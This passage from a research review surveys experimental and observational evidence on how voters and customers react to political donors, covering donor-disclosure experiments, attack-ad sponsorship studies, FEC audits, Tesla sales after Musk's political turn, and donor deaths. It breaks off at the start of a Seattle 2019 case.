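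Still, a C from a panel of experts conveys the experts' judgment of anonymous donors as well as the fact that a candidate has them. Respondents also saw it next to an A, which probably made it look worse. The grades lowered Johnson's trustworthiness rating by 3.9 points, less than half the fall in her vote rating, so distrust explains only part of the loss. People with strong political views, on the left and on the right, punished her most.

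Wood dropped the grades from her second experiment, in 2019, which was a conjoint experiment: respondents choose between two candidates whose profiles list many details, and the researcher varies all the details at random. She showed 1,490 people six pairs of primary candidates each. The profiles covered two policies, professional background, fundraising, compliance with campaign finance law, and whether the candidate had the support of groups with anonymous donors or had discouraged it. The effect of replacing detail B with detail A is

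effect = P(chosen | A) − P(chosen | B)

averaged over respondents and over the combinations of all the other details.

Respondents were 6 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who discouraged anonymous money than candidates who had its support. Breaking disclosure rules by missing a filing deadline reduced a candidate's chances by 12 points. Leaving contributions out of a report reduced them by the same amount, although it looks more like dishonesty. Wood and Grose found a similar reaction in real elections, where incumbents lost votes after random federal audits exposed violations.

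Wood's Republican respondents rewarded candidates for discouraging anonymous money almost as much as Democrats did, by 5 points compared with 7. Republican leaders in Congress have long opposed stricter disclosure rules, so these respondents were evidently not just repeating their party's position.

### How the donor compares with party and policy

Dowling and Miller's first experiment gives the clearest comparison of how a candidate's donors and party affect voters' support. In October 2010, 756 respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study read about a House or Senate candidate and rated their likelihood of voting for him from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied his party and main source of money.

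| Main source of money | Respondent's own party | Party not given | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual citizens | 73.8 | 56.6 | 33.2 |
| Individual citizens and interest groups | 67.7 | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Money he made in the private sector | 69.6 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| Money he inherited | 60.0 | 50.7 | 35.2 |

Adding the words "and interest groups" to the description of a candidate's donors lowered his support by 6 to 7 points in each column. Across the whole sample, the gap was 7.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14. Switching him from the respondent's party to the other party lowered his support by about 41 points. Respondents still preferred, by 34 points, a candidate from their own party with interest-group money to an opponent with only individual donors.

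Party mattered less in the 2012 experiment, but interest-group money lowered the candidate's rating by 0.34 points among people in his party and 0.62 points among people in the other party. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, much of the average penalty came from people who were unlikely to vote for him anyway.

Information about donors can have almost no effect on how people choose between two candidates once they also know the candidates' politics. In another conjoint experiment, 390 American adults chose between invented candidates for governor. Half saw only financial details: the total raised, the average donation, the type of largest donor, that donor's share of the money, and whether most of the money came from inside the state. This group tended to avoid candidates with large average donations, a single dominant donor or mostly out-of-state money. The other half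 also saw each candidate's party, ideology and political experience, and in that group all but one of these effects were indistinguishable from zero.

Out-of-state money was the exception. Respondents still preferred candidates who raised most of their money in their own state, although the effect was only about a third as large as it was without the political information. Democrats, Republicans and independents all showed this preference, and it also appeared when respondents voted on ballot measures. Perhaps it survived because voters can infer from a candidate's party roughly what they would learn from a union or corporate donor, but not where the donors live. The sample was small and had three times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the result needs repeating with a more representative group.

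The results of this experiment and Dowling and Miller's need not conflict. Someone rating a single candidate can mark him down for his donors without giving anything up, but someone choosing between a Democrat and a Republican may have to choose the other party to reject a candidate over a donor. In a primary, voters can reject that candidate and still support their party, so a donor penalty is more likely to change the result there.

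Even in a primary, avoiding a candidate with hidden donors may mean giving up a policy the voter wants. Wood found that respondents rewarded candidates for discouraging anonymous money by 4 to 7 points whether or not they agreed with the candidate's policies, except in the rare cases where the two held opposite extremes. But her first experiment is weak evidence that people would give up a policy to avoid hidden donors. The control group showed no significant preference for Johnson, whose ideology matched their own, so the 20-point gap in ideology apparently mattered little to them and choosing Conley required little sacrifice.

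The two conjoint experiments also differ on secrecy. When people chose a governor from financial details alone, a largest donor labelled "identity not disclosed" hurt a candidate no more than an individual donor did. Wood's respondents read about groups that keep their donors anonymous, which sounds more deliberate. Voters may overlook a missing name in a table but object when told that a donor's identity is being hidden.

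### What voters read into a donor's name

Most of these experiments describe donors in general terms that already have a bad reputation, such as "interest groups" or "PAC". Real donors have names, and voters may not know what the names stand for. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz, in *Heuristic Projection* (2024), studied this problem using real interest groups and respondents' actual representatives. In three studies, voters often assumed that a group shared their views when it didn't, concluded that a representative the group rated highly also shared them, and approved of the representative more. For example, a voter who wants more redistribution might approve of her representative more, rather than less, after learning that Americans for Prosperity, an economically conservative group, gave the representative a perfect rating.

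An unfamiliar donor's name can therefore win a candidate votes from people who would object if they knew what the donor wanted. Leading the Future, the AI-industry super PAC network, has a name that could lead almost anyone to think the group shares their views. For such a group, visibility in the earlier formula should count only the voters who know what the group stands for.

Some billionaires have admirers, as YouGov's polling showed, so telling voters that Elon Musk funds a candidate might lose the candidate some votes and win others. The net effect would probably depend on the party and the district.

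No published experiment appears to have randomly told voters that a named billionaire, a technology company or an AI company is funding a candidate while keeping the candidate's policies the same. Perez-Truglia and Yusof's experiment and Politico's hypothetical contests come closest, but neither isolates a donor's effect on votes. Any estimate of how many votes a candidate loses because of AI-industry money is therefore extrapolated from findings about PACs, interest groups and anonymous donors.

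### From a survey answer to a vote

These experiments come close to measuring d in the earlier formula, the loss if every voter knew about the donor, because the researchers tell everyone in the treatment group. But a fall of 7.7 points in the average likelihood of voting for a candidate could mean losing a larger or smaller share of the vote than 7.7%. If ten firm supporters each go from 90 to 82 on the scale, the average falls by 8 points, but all ten probably still vote for the candidate. If instead one wavering supporter goes from 55 to 45 and the other nine don't change, the average falls by only 1 point, but the candidate may lose a vote.

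Many real voters would never hear about the donor, and those who did would be less likely than Dowling and Miller's respondents to have the donor in mind when they decided. The respondents answered the voting question on the same page as the profile, but a voter may hear about a donor weeks before the election, among much other news. The effect may wear off before they vote, as the effect of the earnings information did in Perez-Truglia and Yusof's experiment.

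The invented candidates also don't respond to the information about their funding. A real candidate can promise to vote against the donor's interests, point out that the opponent takes similar money, or say that the law forbids coordination with a super PAC. Such replies might reduce the penalty, or they might keep the story in the news and tell more voters about the donor. An experiment could test this by showing some respondents the candidate's reply, but these researchers did not.

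The largest omission from these experiments is the campaigning that the money pays for. Every version of Dowling and Miller's 2012 candidate had raised the same $1.3 million, and no respondent saw an advertisement or met a canvasser. In Dudley and Neff's experiment, the candidate who refused PAC money had $9.4 million less than the one who took it. Respondents did not compare the two budgets or the campaigns they would pay for, so having less to spend did not put the candidate at a disadvantage.

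## Experiments that tell voters who paid for an advertisement

Telling voters who paid for an advertisement gives them a reason to resist its message. Experiments with real or realistic advertisements can measure whether this information cancels the advertisement's persuasive effect, which the studies of candidate profiles did not measure.

In the standard design, researchers divide people at random into three groups. One group watches an outside group's attack on a candidate, another watches the same attack and learns about the outside group's donors, and a control group sees neither. The favoured candidate is the attacked candidate's opponent. Let N be that candidate's support among people who saw nothing, A the support among people who saw only the advertisement, and D the support among people who also learned about the donors. Then

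share cancelled = (A − D) / (A − N)

Suppose N is 50% and A is 54%. If D is 53%, disclosure has cancelled a quarter of the gain. At 50%, it has cancelled all of it, and at 48%, the candidate would have been better off without the advertisement. Some researchers show the advertisement to everyone, including the control group, so they can measure the effect of disclosure but not whether the candidate ends up worse off than with no advertisement.

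Disclosure can also hurt the donor's side in different ways, which are easy to confuse:

| Result of disclosure | What changes in people's ratings | What happens to the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker persuasion | The attacked candidate's rating falls less | Gains less, and at worst gains nothing |
| Donor penalty | The favoured candidate's own rating falls | May end up worse off than with no advertisement |
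| Dislike of the group alone | Only the group's rating falls | Keeps the whole gain |

When voters learn who paid for an attack ad, they may find the ad less persuasive, or they may penalize the candidate it was meant to help. Both reactions move votes toward the attacked candidate, so researchers cannot distinguish them by asking only how people would vote. They need separate ratings of the two candidates and the group that paid for the ad.

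### Why an unfamiliar group can do better than a candidate

Advertisements from unfamiliar groups can be very persuasive, which is partly why disclosing who paid for them can reduce their effect. In one experiment, students and other adults watched an advertisement about two invented candidates. The researchers varied whether the sponsor named at the end was a candidate, the National Rifle Association (NRA) or Citizens for a Safer America, a group they had made up. The advertisement was most persuasive when it named the made-up group, apparently because viewers found that group more credible than the other sponsors. Changes to the music, some of the images and the narrator's tone of voice had no consistent effect.

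Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, adds that in the same experiment, the made-up group was only as persuasive as the NRA among people who already liked the NRA. Unlike a well-known group, an unknown one starts without admirers or enemies. Candidates have a different problem, because voters know that a candidate who attacks an opponent wants to win.

Lesenyie draws on a theory that people take advice from those who seem to know the subject and share their interests. A campaign can suggest both with a well-chosen name. Before his main experiment, he asked 160 people to rate groups that had campaigned on ballot measures in California. For trustworthiness, they gave 4.6 out of 7 to Californians for Truth in Labeling, a name created for a single campaign on genetically modified food, and 4.7 to Whole Foods, the grocery chain that helped fund the campaign. They trusted Stop the PG&E Powergrab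 less than the Sierra Club but rated it more knowledgeable about electricity policy, by 3.6 to 2.8 out of 5.

A donor with a poor reputation has the most to gain from a campaign name that doesn't identify it. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) describes a 2010 ballot measure that would have made it harder for Californian communities to set up publicly owned electricity suppliers. The campaign for the measure, called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote, raised $46.5 million, of which $46.4 million came from Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), the state's largest electricity company.

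A more recent case is RBG PAC, which supported Donald Trump in 2024 and took the initials of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late liberal Supreme Court justice. Public Citizen's *Unmasking Musk* (2025) describes how voters learned only after the election that Elon Musk had provided $20 million for its advertisements. Leading the Future has a similar advantage without having to hide its donors, because few voters recognise its name.

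A group that people already know can also be a more effective sponsor than a candidate. In another experiment, adults saw either a real Sierra Club advertisement criticising George W. Bush or an edited version that presented Al Gore as the sponsor. Those who saw the Sierra Club's version found it more credible and persuasive and remembered more of what it said, but were slightly worse at remembering who had sponsored it.

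### What naming the donors does to the message

Naming the donors can remove some or all of this advantage. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) used a real ad attacking Robin Carnahan, Missouri's Democratic Senate candidate in 2010. American Crossroads, a super PAC founded by the Republican strategists Karl Rove and Ed Gillespie, sponsored the ad. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), 1,213 people watched it. Some then saw a list of the group's five largest donors and how much each had given, and the ad was less effective on them.

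Dowling and Wichowsky think people discounted the message once they knew about the financial interests behind it. This is plausible, but participants were asked which candidate they supported, and they could also have moved toward Carnahan because the donors put them off her opponent.

*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler 2015) directly compared attack advertisements from groups and candidates, using an invented campaign. The experiment varied whether a candidate or an unknown group sponsored the attack, whether the group relied on small or large donors, and whether people learned about the donors from a news report or from the advertisement itself. Without donor disclosure, the unknown group's attack was more effective than the candidate's, but the two were equally effective once people learned about the donors. Disclosure therefore removed the group's advantage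 over the candidate, which was much smaller than the advertisement's whole effect.

Ridout and colleagues also found that disclosure gave small-donor groups no advantage over groups with large donors. If viewers were punishing wealth, a group with thousands of small donors should have kept more of its influence than a group with a few rich ones. Perhaps any information about donors reminds viewers that somebody paid for the message to change their vote. Dowling and Miller's respondents likewise rated a candidate lower for interest-group money but not clearly higher for money from individuals.

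Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, show how much of an attack can survive disclosure. They recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk to read about an invented race for a state senate between Mike Erickson, the incumbent, and James Cook. Everyone rated both men, watched a professionally produced attack on Erickson and rated them again. The notice at the end varied:

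- An ordinary notice said that USA Forward, an invented group, had paid for the advertisement.
- Another version added that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors."
- A third version listed four top donors, from Ted Clayton ($3 million) to Telanova Technologies ($1.1 million).
- In a fourth version, Cook himself was the sponsor.
- A control group saw the attack with no notice.

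Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale in every group, and at the end only 16% of respondents said they would vote for him. The attack did him the least damage when it came from Cook. Naming the donors also seemed to reduce the damage, but the difference from the control group could have been due to chance. Erickson's vote share was about the same with the donor list as with Cook's name. Both shares were significantly higher than when the sponsoring group said it didn't disclose its donors, but not significantly higher than with the ordinary notice.

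The donor list showed viewers that four donors had given USA Forward a total of $8.6 million, and the attack still worked. Because the donors were fictional, viewers could react only to the sums and to whether the money came from a person or a company. A donor whom people already disliked might have hurt the group more.

Weaker persuasion fits into the earlier formula as a reduction in g, the points won by persuasion. If learning about the donor destroys a share c of the advertisement's effect, the candidate keeps

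g(S) × (1 − cv)

where v is visibility, as before. Suppose an advertising campaign is worth four points and disclosure destroys a quarter of its effect. The candidate keeps three points if every viewer notices the donors, and about 3.9 if only 9% do. Since c cannot be more than 1, the candidate ends up behind only if the donor also costs the candidate votes directly or provokes counter-mobilisation.

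The advertising experiments provide little evidence of such a direct loss. Dowling and colleagues asked people to rate Cook, the candidate who benefited from the attack, but reported only the ratings of Erickson and USA Forward. Lesenyie's 2020 experiments come closer, finding that people who saw an advertisement naming a donor they did not find credible were less likely to support the donor's side of a ballot measure than people who saw the same advertisement without the name. But their support may still have been higher than if they had seen no advertisement, and a ballot measure has no candidate for voters to blame.

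### Who gets the blame for an attack

Lesenyie's 2024 review lists Brooks and Murov (2012) among the studies that found that attacking an opponent could lower a candidate's own rating as well as the opponent's. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, tested whether candidates can avoid this damage by leaving the attack to someone else. In three experiments, they showed people the same negative advertisement and varied only whether the sponsor was a candidate, a party or a group.

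Pacific Standard's *Five Studies* reports that people viewed the candidate least favourably when he sponsored the attack himself, more favourably when a party did, and most favourably when an outside group did. Dowling and Wichowsky's preferred explanation is that many voters do not connect candidates with the advertisements that parties and groups run on their behalf.

These people were punishing candidates for attacking, however, and might react differently to a candidate's donors. But a voter who doesn't connect the advertisement with the candidate has no reason to blame the candidate for the donors it names. Attack advertisements can make that connection hard to see. The script about Erickson, for example, lists his votes on taxes, welfare and his own pay but doesn't mention Cook.

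The evidence that viewers take out their anger on the group instead is weak. In the USA Forward experiment, people rated the group lowest when they had seen its donors. That rating was not significantly lower than with the ordinary notice or the notice about undisclosed donors, which are the fairest comparisons. It was lower, by a lenient statistical standard, than the ratings from people who had seen no notice or had seen Cook named as the sponsor, but those people had not learned from the advertisement that USA Forward was involved.

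Whether a candidate escapes blame also depends on whether anyone points out their connection to the group that paid for the advertisement. Julia Johnson, the invented primary candidate in the previous section, lost support because anonymous donors funded the groups backing her, but the researcher had told respondents whom those groups were helping. An opponent can do the same in a real campaign by saying who paid for an advertisement and which candidate it was supposed to help.

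Researchers disagree about how well outside groups shield candidates from blame for attack ads once voters know more about the groups. Ridout and colleagues found that disclosure made group and candidate attacks equally effective, but Dowling and Wichowsky warned in 2015 that disclosing a group's ideological interests might not remove all of its advantage. Disclosing donors may work differently from disclosing interests. Donor names can make the message less believable, but the candidate still avoids blame for the attack.

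### Lists, news reports and small print

The ordinary notice at the end of an advertisement seems to do very little. It made no significant difference to the attack on Erickson. In three of the six advertisements in Lesenyie's 2020 study, a notice that gave only the campaign's name had no more effect than no notice. Showing the notice earlier may not help either. *Reading the Fine Print?*, a policy brief by Lesenyie (2016), reported that people were equally able to recall the sponsor whether the notice appeared in the first or last five seconds.

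More information about donors doesn't always make disclosure more effective. In Dowling and Wichowsky's 2013 experiment, the plain list of donors weakened the attack on Carnahan, but a news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. They compared the list to the nutritional information on food, which people can take in at a glance. The names may have been harder to pick out in an article.

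Yet the largest effect of all came from a news article reporting that American Crossroads was keeping its donors secret. This agrees with Johnson's loss of support over anonymous donors, but not with the USA Forward experiment, where a notice that the group did not disclose its donors was ineffective. Heather Gerken, a law professor at Yale, had proposed that notice to reduce the advantage of dark money. Dowling and colleagues suggest that it was too subtle. It was half a sentence at the end of an attack ad and may have looked like legal boilerplate, whereas an article can explain why the secrecy matters.

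If that is right, small print poses little risk to a hidden donor compared with journalists. Dowling and colleagues cite a count from the 2014 state elections that is consistent with this. Nonprofits that kept their donors secret supported the winner or attacked the loser in 63% of the races where they spent money, compared with just under half for all outside groups. This doesn't show that secrecy won any of those races, because the nonprofits may have picked easier ones.

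Another difficulty is that people in these experiments receive the donor information whether they want it or not. David Primo, a political scientist, let some participants choose what to read in a 2015 experiment for the Institute for Justice, which argues that disclosure laws for ballot campaigns do more harm than good. According to the Institute for Free Speech, more than 1,000 registered voters in Florida gave their views on a hypothetical ballot measure. Those with a choice could look at 12 newspaper articles, a voter guide and two campaign advertisements, and they showed little interest in the items about donors. Primo also found that disclosure did not improve voters' knowledge of where interest groups stood on the measure.

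The Institute for Justice has an interest in this result, and people can react to a donor without learning anything about interest groups' positions. But the lack of curiosity is easy to believe, and it suggests that most voters will see donor information only if somebody shows it to them.

### When voters also hear from the other side

In a real campaign, viewers usually also hear arguments against an advertisement. Lesenyie's *Ads and Editorials* included such arguments in an experiment with 327 students at a Californian university, most of them liberals, who watched real advertisements about ballot measures from 2010 and 2012. Some first read a newspaper editorial arguing for the opposite vote, and some saw a notice naming the campaign and a major donor whom earlier participants had considered credible. The percentages below are the shares of students who sided with the advertisement.

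| Advertisement and named donor | No editorial, no notice | No editorial, notice | Editorial, no notice | Editorial, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the electricity measure (Sierra Club) | 76% | 75% | 49% | 67% |
| Against the tax measure (Nature Conservancy) | 75% | 73% | 61% | 60% |

The editorial about electricity made the advertisement lose 27 points, a far larger change than most of the disclosure effects in these experiments. The notice then restored 18 points. The notice made no difference to the advertisement about taxes, and no significant difference to a third advertisement, which supported labels on genetically modified food and named Whole Foods as a donor. Disclosure can therefore help an advertisement when viewers trust the donor, but in this study it helped only one of the three advertisements.

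Lesenyie attributes the 18 points to the Sierra Club's credibility. However, the notice also named the campaign, Stop the PG&E Powergrab, so viewers could see which company stood to gain from the measure. Some may have been reacting against PG&E rather than following the Sierra Club. In that case, the notice worked more like an attack on the other side's donor than a disclosure of the advertisement's own donors.

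The students also read the editorial before the advertisement, whereas an opponent normally replies after an advertisement has started running. The editorials argued about policy and did not criticise the donors. An experiment closer to a real campaign would follow the outside group's advertisement with a reply in which the opposing candidate names the donor and the candidate who benefits.

Lesenyie also thinks that experiments with invented candidates exaggerate the effects of disclosure. People with no opinion of Mike Erickson have little to judge him by except the advertisement and the notice. Voters who have known their senator for ten years, and will see dozens of advertisements before they vote, should be harder to sway.

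### Whether the effect lasts

Dowling and colleagues asked people about Erickson right after the attack advertisement, when both the donors and the accusations were fresh in their minds. Lesenyie notes that laboratory experiments tend to measure such short-term effects. Election day may be weeks later, and by then viewers may remember only the accusations or only the donors.

Psychologists call one version of this the sleeper effect. A psychology textbook from Macmillan explains that people may remember what a message said after they have forgotten where it came from, so their distrust of the source no longer keeps the message from persuading them. This is more likely if they judged the message by its source without thinking much about what it said. A viewer who dismisses an attack ad because a billionaire paid for it might later remember only that the candidate had voted for a pay rise.

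The people who remembered more from the Sierra Club's advertisement were slightly worse at naming its sponsor, so they were already partway to remembering the message without its source. If voters remember the accusations longer than the donor's name, a notice naming the donor would have the most effect in the minutes after the advertisement and the least on election day, unless opponents kept repeating the name.

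## Evidence from real votes and purchases

A few studies have examined real elections and car purchases, with comparison groups good enough to separate cause from coincidence. None measures the donor penalty directly. They cover an interest group's endorsement, illegal campaign finance, a billionaire's car company and the deaths of rich donors.

### Costs to the candidate

Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009), in *Educating the Least Informed*, came closest with a field experiment. A well-known liberal interest group had endorsed two Democrats in close races for the Pennsylvania state house in 2006. Its canvassers tried to reach a random selection of the group's core supporters and of Republicans it hoped to win over, and told those they reached about the endorsement. Because the selection was random, the voters they left alone formed a fair comparison group.

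Canvassers never find everybody at home, so studies like this one compare everyone chosen for a visit, including people who didn't open the door, with a comparison group that was left alone. Dividing the difference by the share of people reached gives the effect on those who spoke to a canvasser. For example, if canvassers reach half of their list, and support for the Democrat is two points lower across the whole list than in the comparison group, then the conversations lowered support for the Democrat by four points among the people who had them.

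The approach to Republicans backfired. They took the endorsement as a reason to vote against the Democrat. It helped some who knew little about politics decide, since a conservative voter probably wouldn't like a candidate backed by a liberal group.

Voters can therefore treat a supporter's identity as a warning even when they don't suspect corruption or resent wealth. These Republicans disagreed with the group, but they had to know what it stood for. A canvasser can explain that on the doorstep, but voters can't learn it from a super PAC's name if the name is bland.

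Ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say afterwards about how they voted. Comparing people who were visited with people who weren't also can't separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of irritation at finding a political opponent at the door. Still, the group chose these Republicans because it thought they might be persuadable, so the result is unlikely to come from a few diehards. The group could have avoided the damage by visiting only its own supporters, but a donor who pays for television advertising can't choose the audience so precisely.

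The Federal Election Commission unintentionally created a larger test in the 1970s. Its auditors had previously worked for Congress's audit office, where they checked every Senate campaign, but there were far too many House campaigns to check them all. Wood and Grose (2019) explain in *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* that the auditors settled on 10% of House seats and used a computer to pick them. According to their early report on the project, the Commission adopted the policy in November 1976, too late for candidates to have cleaned up that year's campaigns in anticipation.

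The audits found violations in 43% of cases, including contributions above the legal limit and illegal spending. Many members not drawn for an audit had presumably broken the rules too, but their voters never heard about it. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, Wood and Grose reported that incumbents whose audits revealed violations did about 5 percentage points worse at the next election than incumbents who were not audited.

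Comparing the exposed violators directly with all the unaudited members would be misleading, because people who break campaign finance rules may be weaker candidates anyway. Wood and Grose used a statistical method called two-stage least squares, which in its simplest form works like the canvassing calculation:

effect of an exposed violation = (average vote of audited members − average vote of unaudited members) / share of audits that found violations

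A 5-point loss among the 43% of audited members with exposed violations works out to an average loss of about 2.2 points across all audited members, assuming that a clean audit changes no votes. If a clean audit instead lowered a member's vote by one point, the same average would imply a loss of only about 3.7 points from an exposed violation. If it raised the vote by one point, the implied loss would be about 6.3 points.

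Both possibilities are realistic. The Commission told reporters that the audits were routine but didn't publish the list of seats it had drawn, so voters may have assumed it suspected the members it audited. Audited members evidently worried about their voters. On average, they made one more trip home to their districts than unaudited members, and those with violations made three more. Yet in their early report, Wood and Grose found that audited candidates did better than unaudited ones, especially if their audits were clean.

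The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons. A tenth of the House is 43 or 44 seats, so the estimate depends on about 19 exposed members. With so few, a couple of unusual races could move the average. The USC Price School's report of a lecture by Wood and Grose gives a much larger loss, between 7.75% and 14.5%.

Some incumbents left office without facing voters again. According to Daily Trojan's *Price hosts professors to discuss campaign transparency* (2017), early figures showed that audited members without violations were 5% more likely to retire or resign, and violators 10% more likely. If the members with the most embarrassing audits left, the vote shares of those who stayed understate the audits' electoral damage.

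The audits show what happens when news has to reach voters through newspapers and opponents. In the earlier formula, they measure v times d, whereas a survey experiment measures d alone. Nobody knows how many voters heard about the audits. If a quarter did, a 5-point loss overall would mean a 20-point loss among those who knew.

However, the Commission exposed lawbreaking by the candidates themselves, and a candidate with a billionaire's lawful support has done nothing comparable. In Wood's 2019 survey experiment, candidates lost about twice as much support for breaking disclosure rules as for having anonymous donors. A candidate with a lawful but unpopular donor would probably lose less support than candidates whose violations were exposed in the 1970s.

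Voters may also have become more forgiving. The audits followed the Watergate scandal, which involved illegal campaign money. Wood and Grose acknowledge that many people now prefer a corrupt politician from their own party to an honest one from the other. They cite the political scientist Scott Basinger, who found no link between campaign finance scandals and vote share in the four decades since. Basinger's study had no random draw, so it is weaker evidence about cause, but it covers a period much more like the present.

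### Costs to the donor

A donor's customers can also react, without waiting for an election. Most earlier research on how customers respond to outspoken chief executives used surveys or stated intentions. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), by Yale economists Gillingham, Kotchen and two colleagues, instead tracks purchases, using monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in each US county from March 2020 to April 2025. It measures each county's politics by the Democratic share of its presidential vote, averaged over 2020 and 2024.

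Tesla's sales levelled off after mid-2022, but this may have been because it had few new models and other carmakers were bringing out electric cars of their own. To test whether the politics of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also played a part, Gillingham and colleagues compared how sales changed in Democratic and Republican counties within the same state. Ageing models should put off both parties' voters, while anger at Musk's politics should reduce sales mainly among Democrats, who had been Tesla's best customers.

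They dated the change from October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. The table shows how the gap between an entirely Democratic county and an entirely Republican one changed each month, in new registrations per 10,000 vehicles. A positive number means sales in the Democratic county were pulling ahead.

| Vehicles | Monthly change before October 2022 | Monthly change afterwards | Difference |
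|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas | +0.147 | −0.048 | −0.195 |
| Other electric and hybrid vehicles | +0.171 | +0.361 | +0.191 |

Democrats had been moving towards Tesla faster than Republicans, and then the trend reversed. The small difference of 0.195 accumulated, so that by April 2025, 30 months later, the Democratic county was buying almost six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than if the old trend had continued. Rivals gained almost exactly what Tesla lost, which suggests that people who gave up on Tesla bought another electric or hybrid vehicle instead.

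This method assumes that the old trend would have continued for two and a half years, which becomes harder to believe towards the end. The economists' second method drops that assumption and compares Tesla directly with its rivals. Before October 2022, the partisan gap had changed in much the same way for both, so the economists could attribute any later divergence to Musk. They halved the result because a buyer who switches from a Tesla to a rival widens the difference by two vehicles, one lost by Tesla and one gained by the rival.

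Tesla lost an estimated 1.02 million vehicle sales by the first method and 1.26 million by the second. It sold about 1.5 million over the same period, so on these estimates it lost 40 to 45% of the sales it would otherwise have made. Rivals' extra sales made up 17 to 22% of the electric and hybrid vehicles they sold.

The second method may count some ordinary competition as political backlash, because rivals launched many electric cars after 2022 and Democrats might have been quicker than Republicans to try them whatever Musk did. This matters most for the study's largest estimate, that Tesla's monthly sales in early 2025 would have been about 150% higher without Musk's politics. The evidence for the reversal is more convincing than the estimate of exactly how many sales Tesla lost.

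Republicans didn't make up for the customers Tesla lost. In NBC polls between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% to 92%, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%. But sales in the most Republican counties continued much as before. In a YouGov survey from March 2025, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own or wouldn't consider a Tesla. Only 3% of Republican voters said he attracted them to the brand, and 7% said he put them off.

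Gillingham and colleagues cite the psychological explanation that people are more willing to reject a product for something they dislike than to buy it for something they like. A Republican may admire Musk and still not want an electric car. If voters behave the same way, a donor whom half the country loves and half hates could drive more voters away from a candidate than he attracts. This is only a guess, because the study has no data on votes.

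It also can't isolate the effect of Musk's donations. Sales began to decline in 2022, after he bought Twitter, laid off much of its staff and relaxed its rules on extremist content. He spent about $300 million supporting Republicans in the 2024 election, and then led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. The losses seem to have accelerated in the last months of 2024, when he became closely tied to Trump's campaign. That could reflect his donations, his appearances with Trump or the expectation that he would help run the government.

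The data end in April 2025, the month of the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in which Musk's spending became an issue, so they can't show whether customers came back after he left government.

### Why customers leave more easily than voters

The studies of endorsements, audits and car sales exposed different things to different people:

| Study | What became visible | Who could see it | Who paid |
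|---|---|---|---|
| Arceneaux and Kolodny | A liberal group's endorsement | Voters whom its canvassers reached | The endorsed Democrats, among Republicans |
| Wood and Grose | Violations of campaign finance law | Anyone who followed the news or heard it from an opponent | The incumbents who had broken the rules |
| Gillingham and colleagues | Musk's politics, including his donations | Almost everybody | Tesla and its shareholders |

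Tesla's loss looks far larger than the loss of votes in the audits, but the two aren't directly comparable, because car buyers who objected to Musk could choose another electric car and give up very little, while voters who object to a candidate's donor may have to switch parties to act on their objection.

A boycott can also work without a majority. A company that loses a quarter of its customers loses a quarter of its sales, but a candidate loses almost nothing by angering the opposing party's voters, since few of them would have voted for the candidate anyway. Democrats could punish Musk much more effectively as car buyers than as voters, because many of them had been buying his cars and hardly any had been voting for his candidates.

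Few political donors are as exposed to consumer backlash as Musk was. Tesla sells directly to the public under a brand that people associate with him, and its best customers belonged to the party he opposed. A donor whose company sells mainly to other businesses, or whose customers share his politics, has less to fear. The losses may also fall on people who had no say in the donor's politics, as they did on Tesla's other shareholders. A donor as rich as Musk may be willing to lose a large sum in exchange for political influence.

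### What candidates lose when a donor dies

Candidates backed by the biggest donors tend to win more votes, but the donors may be picking likely winners. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, addressed this by studying what happens when a donor dies, as Babenko and colleagues had done for votes in Congress. They identified the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle, found 278 deaths among them, and followed the candidates the deceased donors had supported in House elections from 2008 to 2018.

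A candidate's chance of winning fell by about 2.8 percentage points after a top donor died, and by as much as 9.5 points in tight races. If rich donors lost candidates more votes than their money won, the chance of winning should have risen. Vote share fell by only 0.3 points on average and 1.2 points in competitive contests, but a small change can decide a close election. Before the deaths, these candidates had been doing no worse than others. The deaths of people who had similar ties to a candidate, such as living in the same state, but had never given the candidate money had no significant effect.

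The dead donors' own contributions to each candidate were often too small to explain these losses. Battaglini and colleagues found that other donors also gave less after a death, and that PACs and super PACs bought less advertising for the candidate. Other political insiders apparently take a gift from a well-connected donor as a sign that a candidate is worth backing. A famous donor can therefore attract money while putting voters off, and the candidate may gain on balance.

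The losses were larger when the donor was especially prominent, such as someone who had appeared on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. This is the best available evidence that rich donors' support usually helps candidates more than any backlash hurts them. But the researchers didn't measure whether voters knew about the donors, and a donor who is prominent among fundraisers isn't necessarily notorious among the public. Many of YouGov's respondents, for example, had no opinion of Charles Koch.

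## Elections in which a donor became the issue

If the study of donors' deaths is right, rich donors' support usually helps candidates. A few famous elections look like exceptions: a donor spent heavily, the spending became a campaign issue, and the donor's candidate lost. But the candidate might have lost anyway, perhaps by more. To judge whether the donor caused the defeat, we need some idea of how the candidate would have done without the donor, usually from a similar candidate on the same ballot or an earlier election for the same office. (Wealthy people who pay for their own campaigns, such as Tom Steyer and Vivek Ramaswamy, pose a different question, because voters can't reject the donor and keep the candidate.)

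### Amazon in Seattle, 2019

Seven of the nine seats on Seattle's city council were up for election in November 2019. Amazon, which is based in the city, gave about $1.5 million to the local chamber of commerce's political committee, which supported the more business-friendly candidate in each race. The year before, the council had passed a tax on large employers, then repealed it about a month later under pressure from Amazon and other companies.

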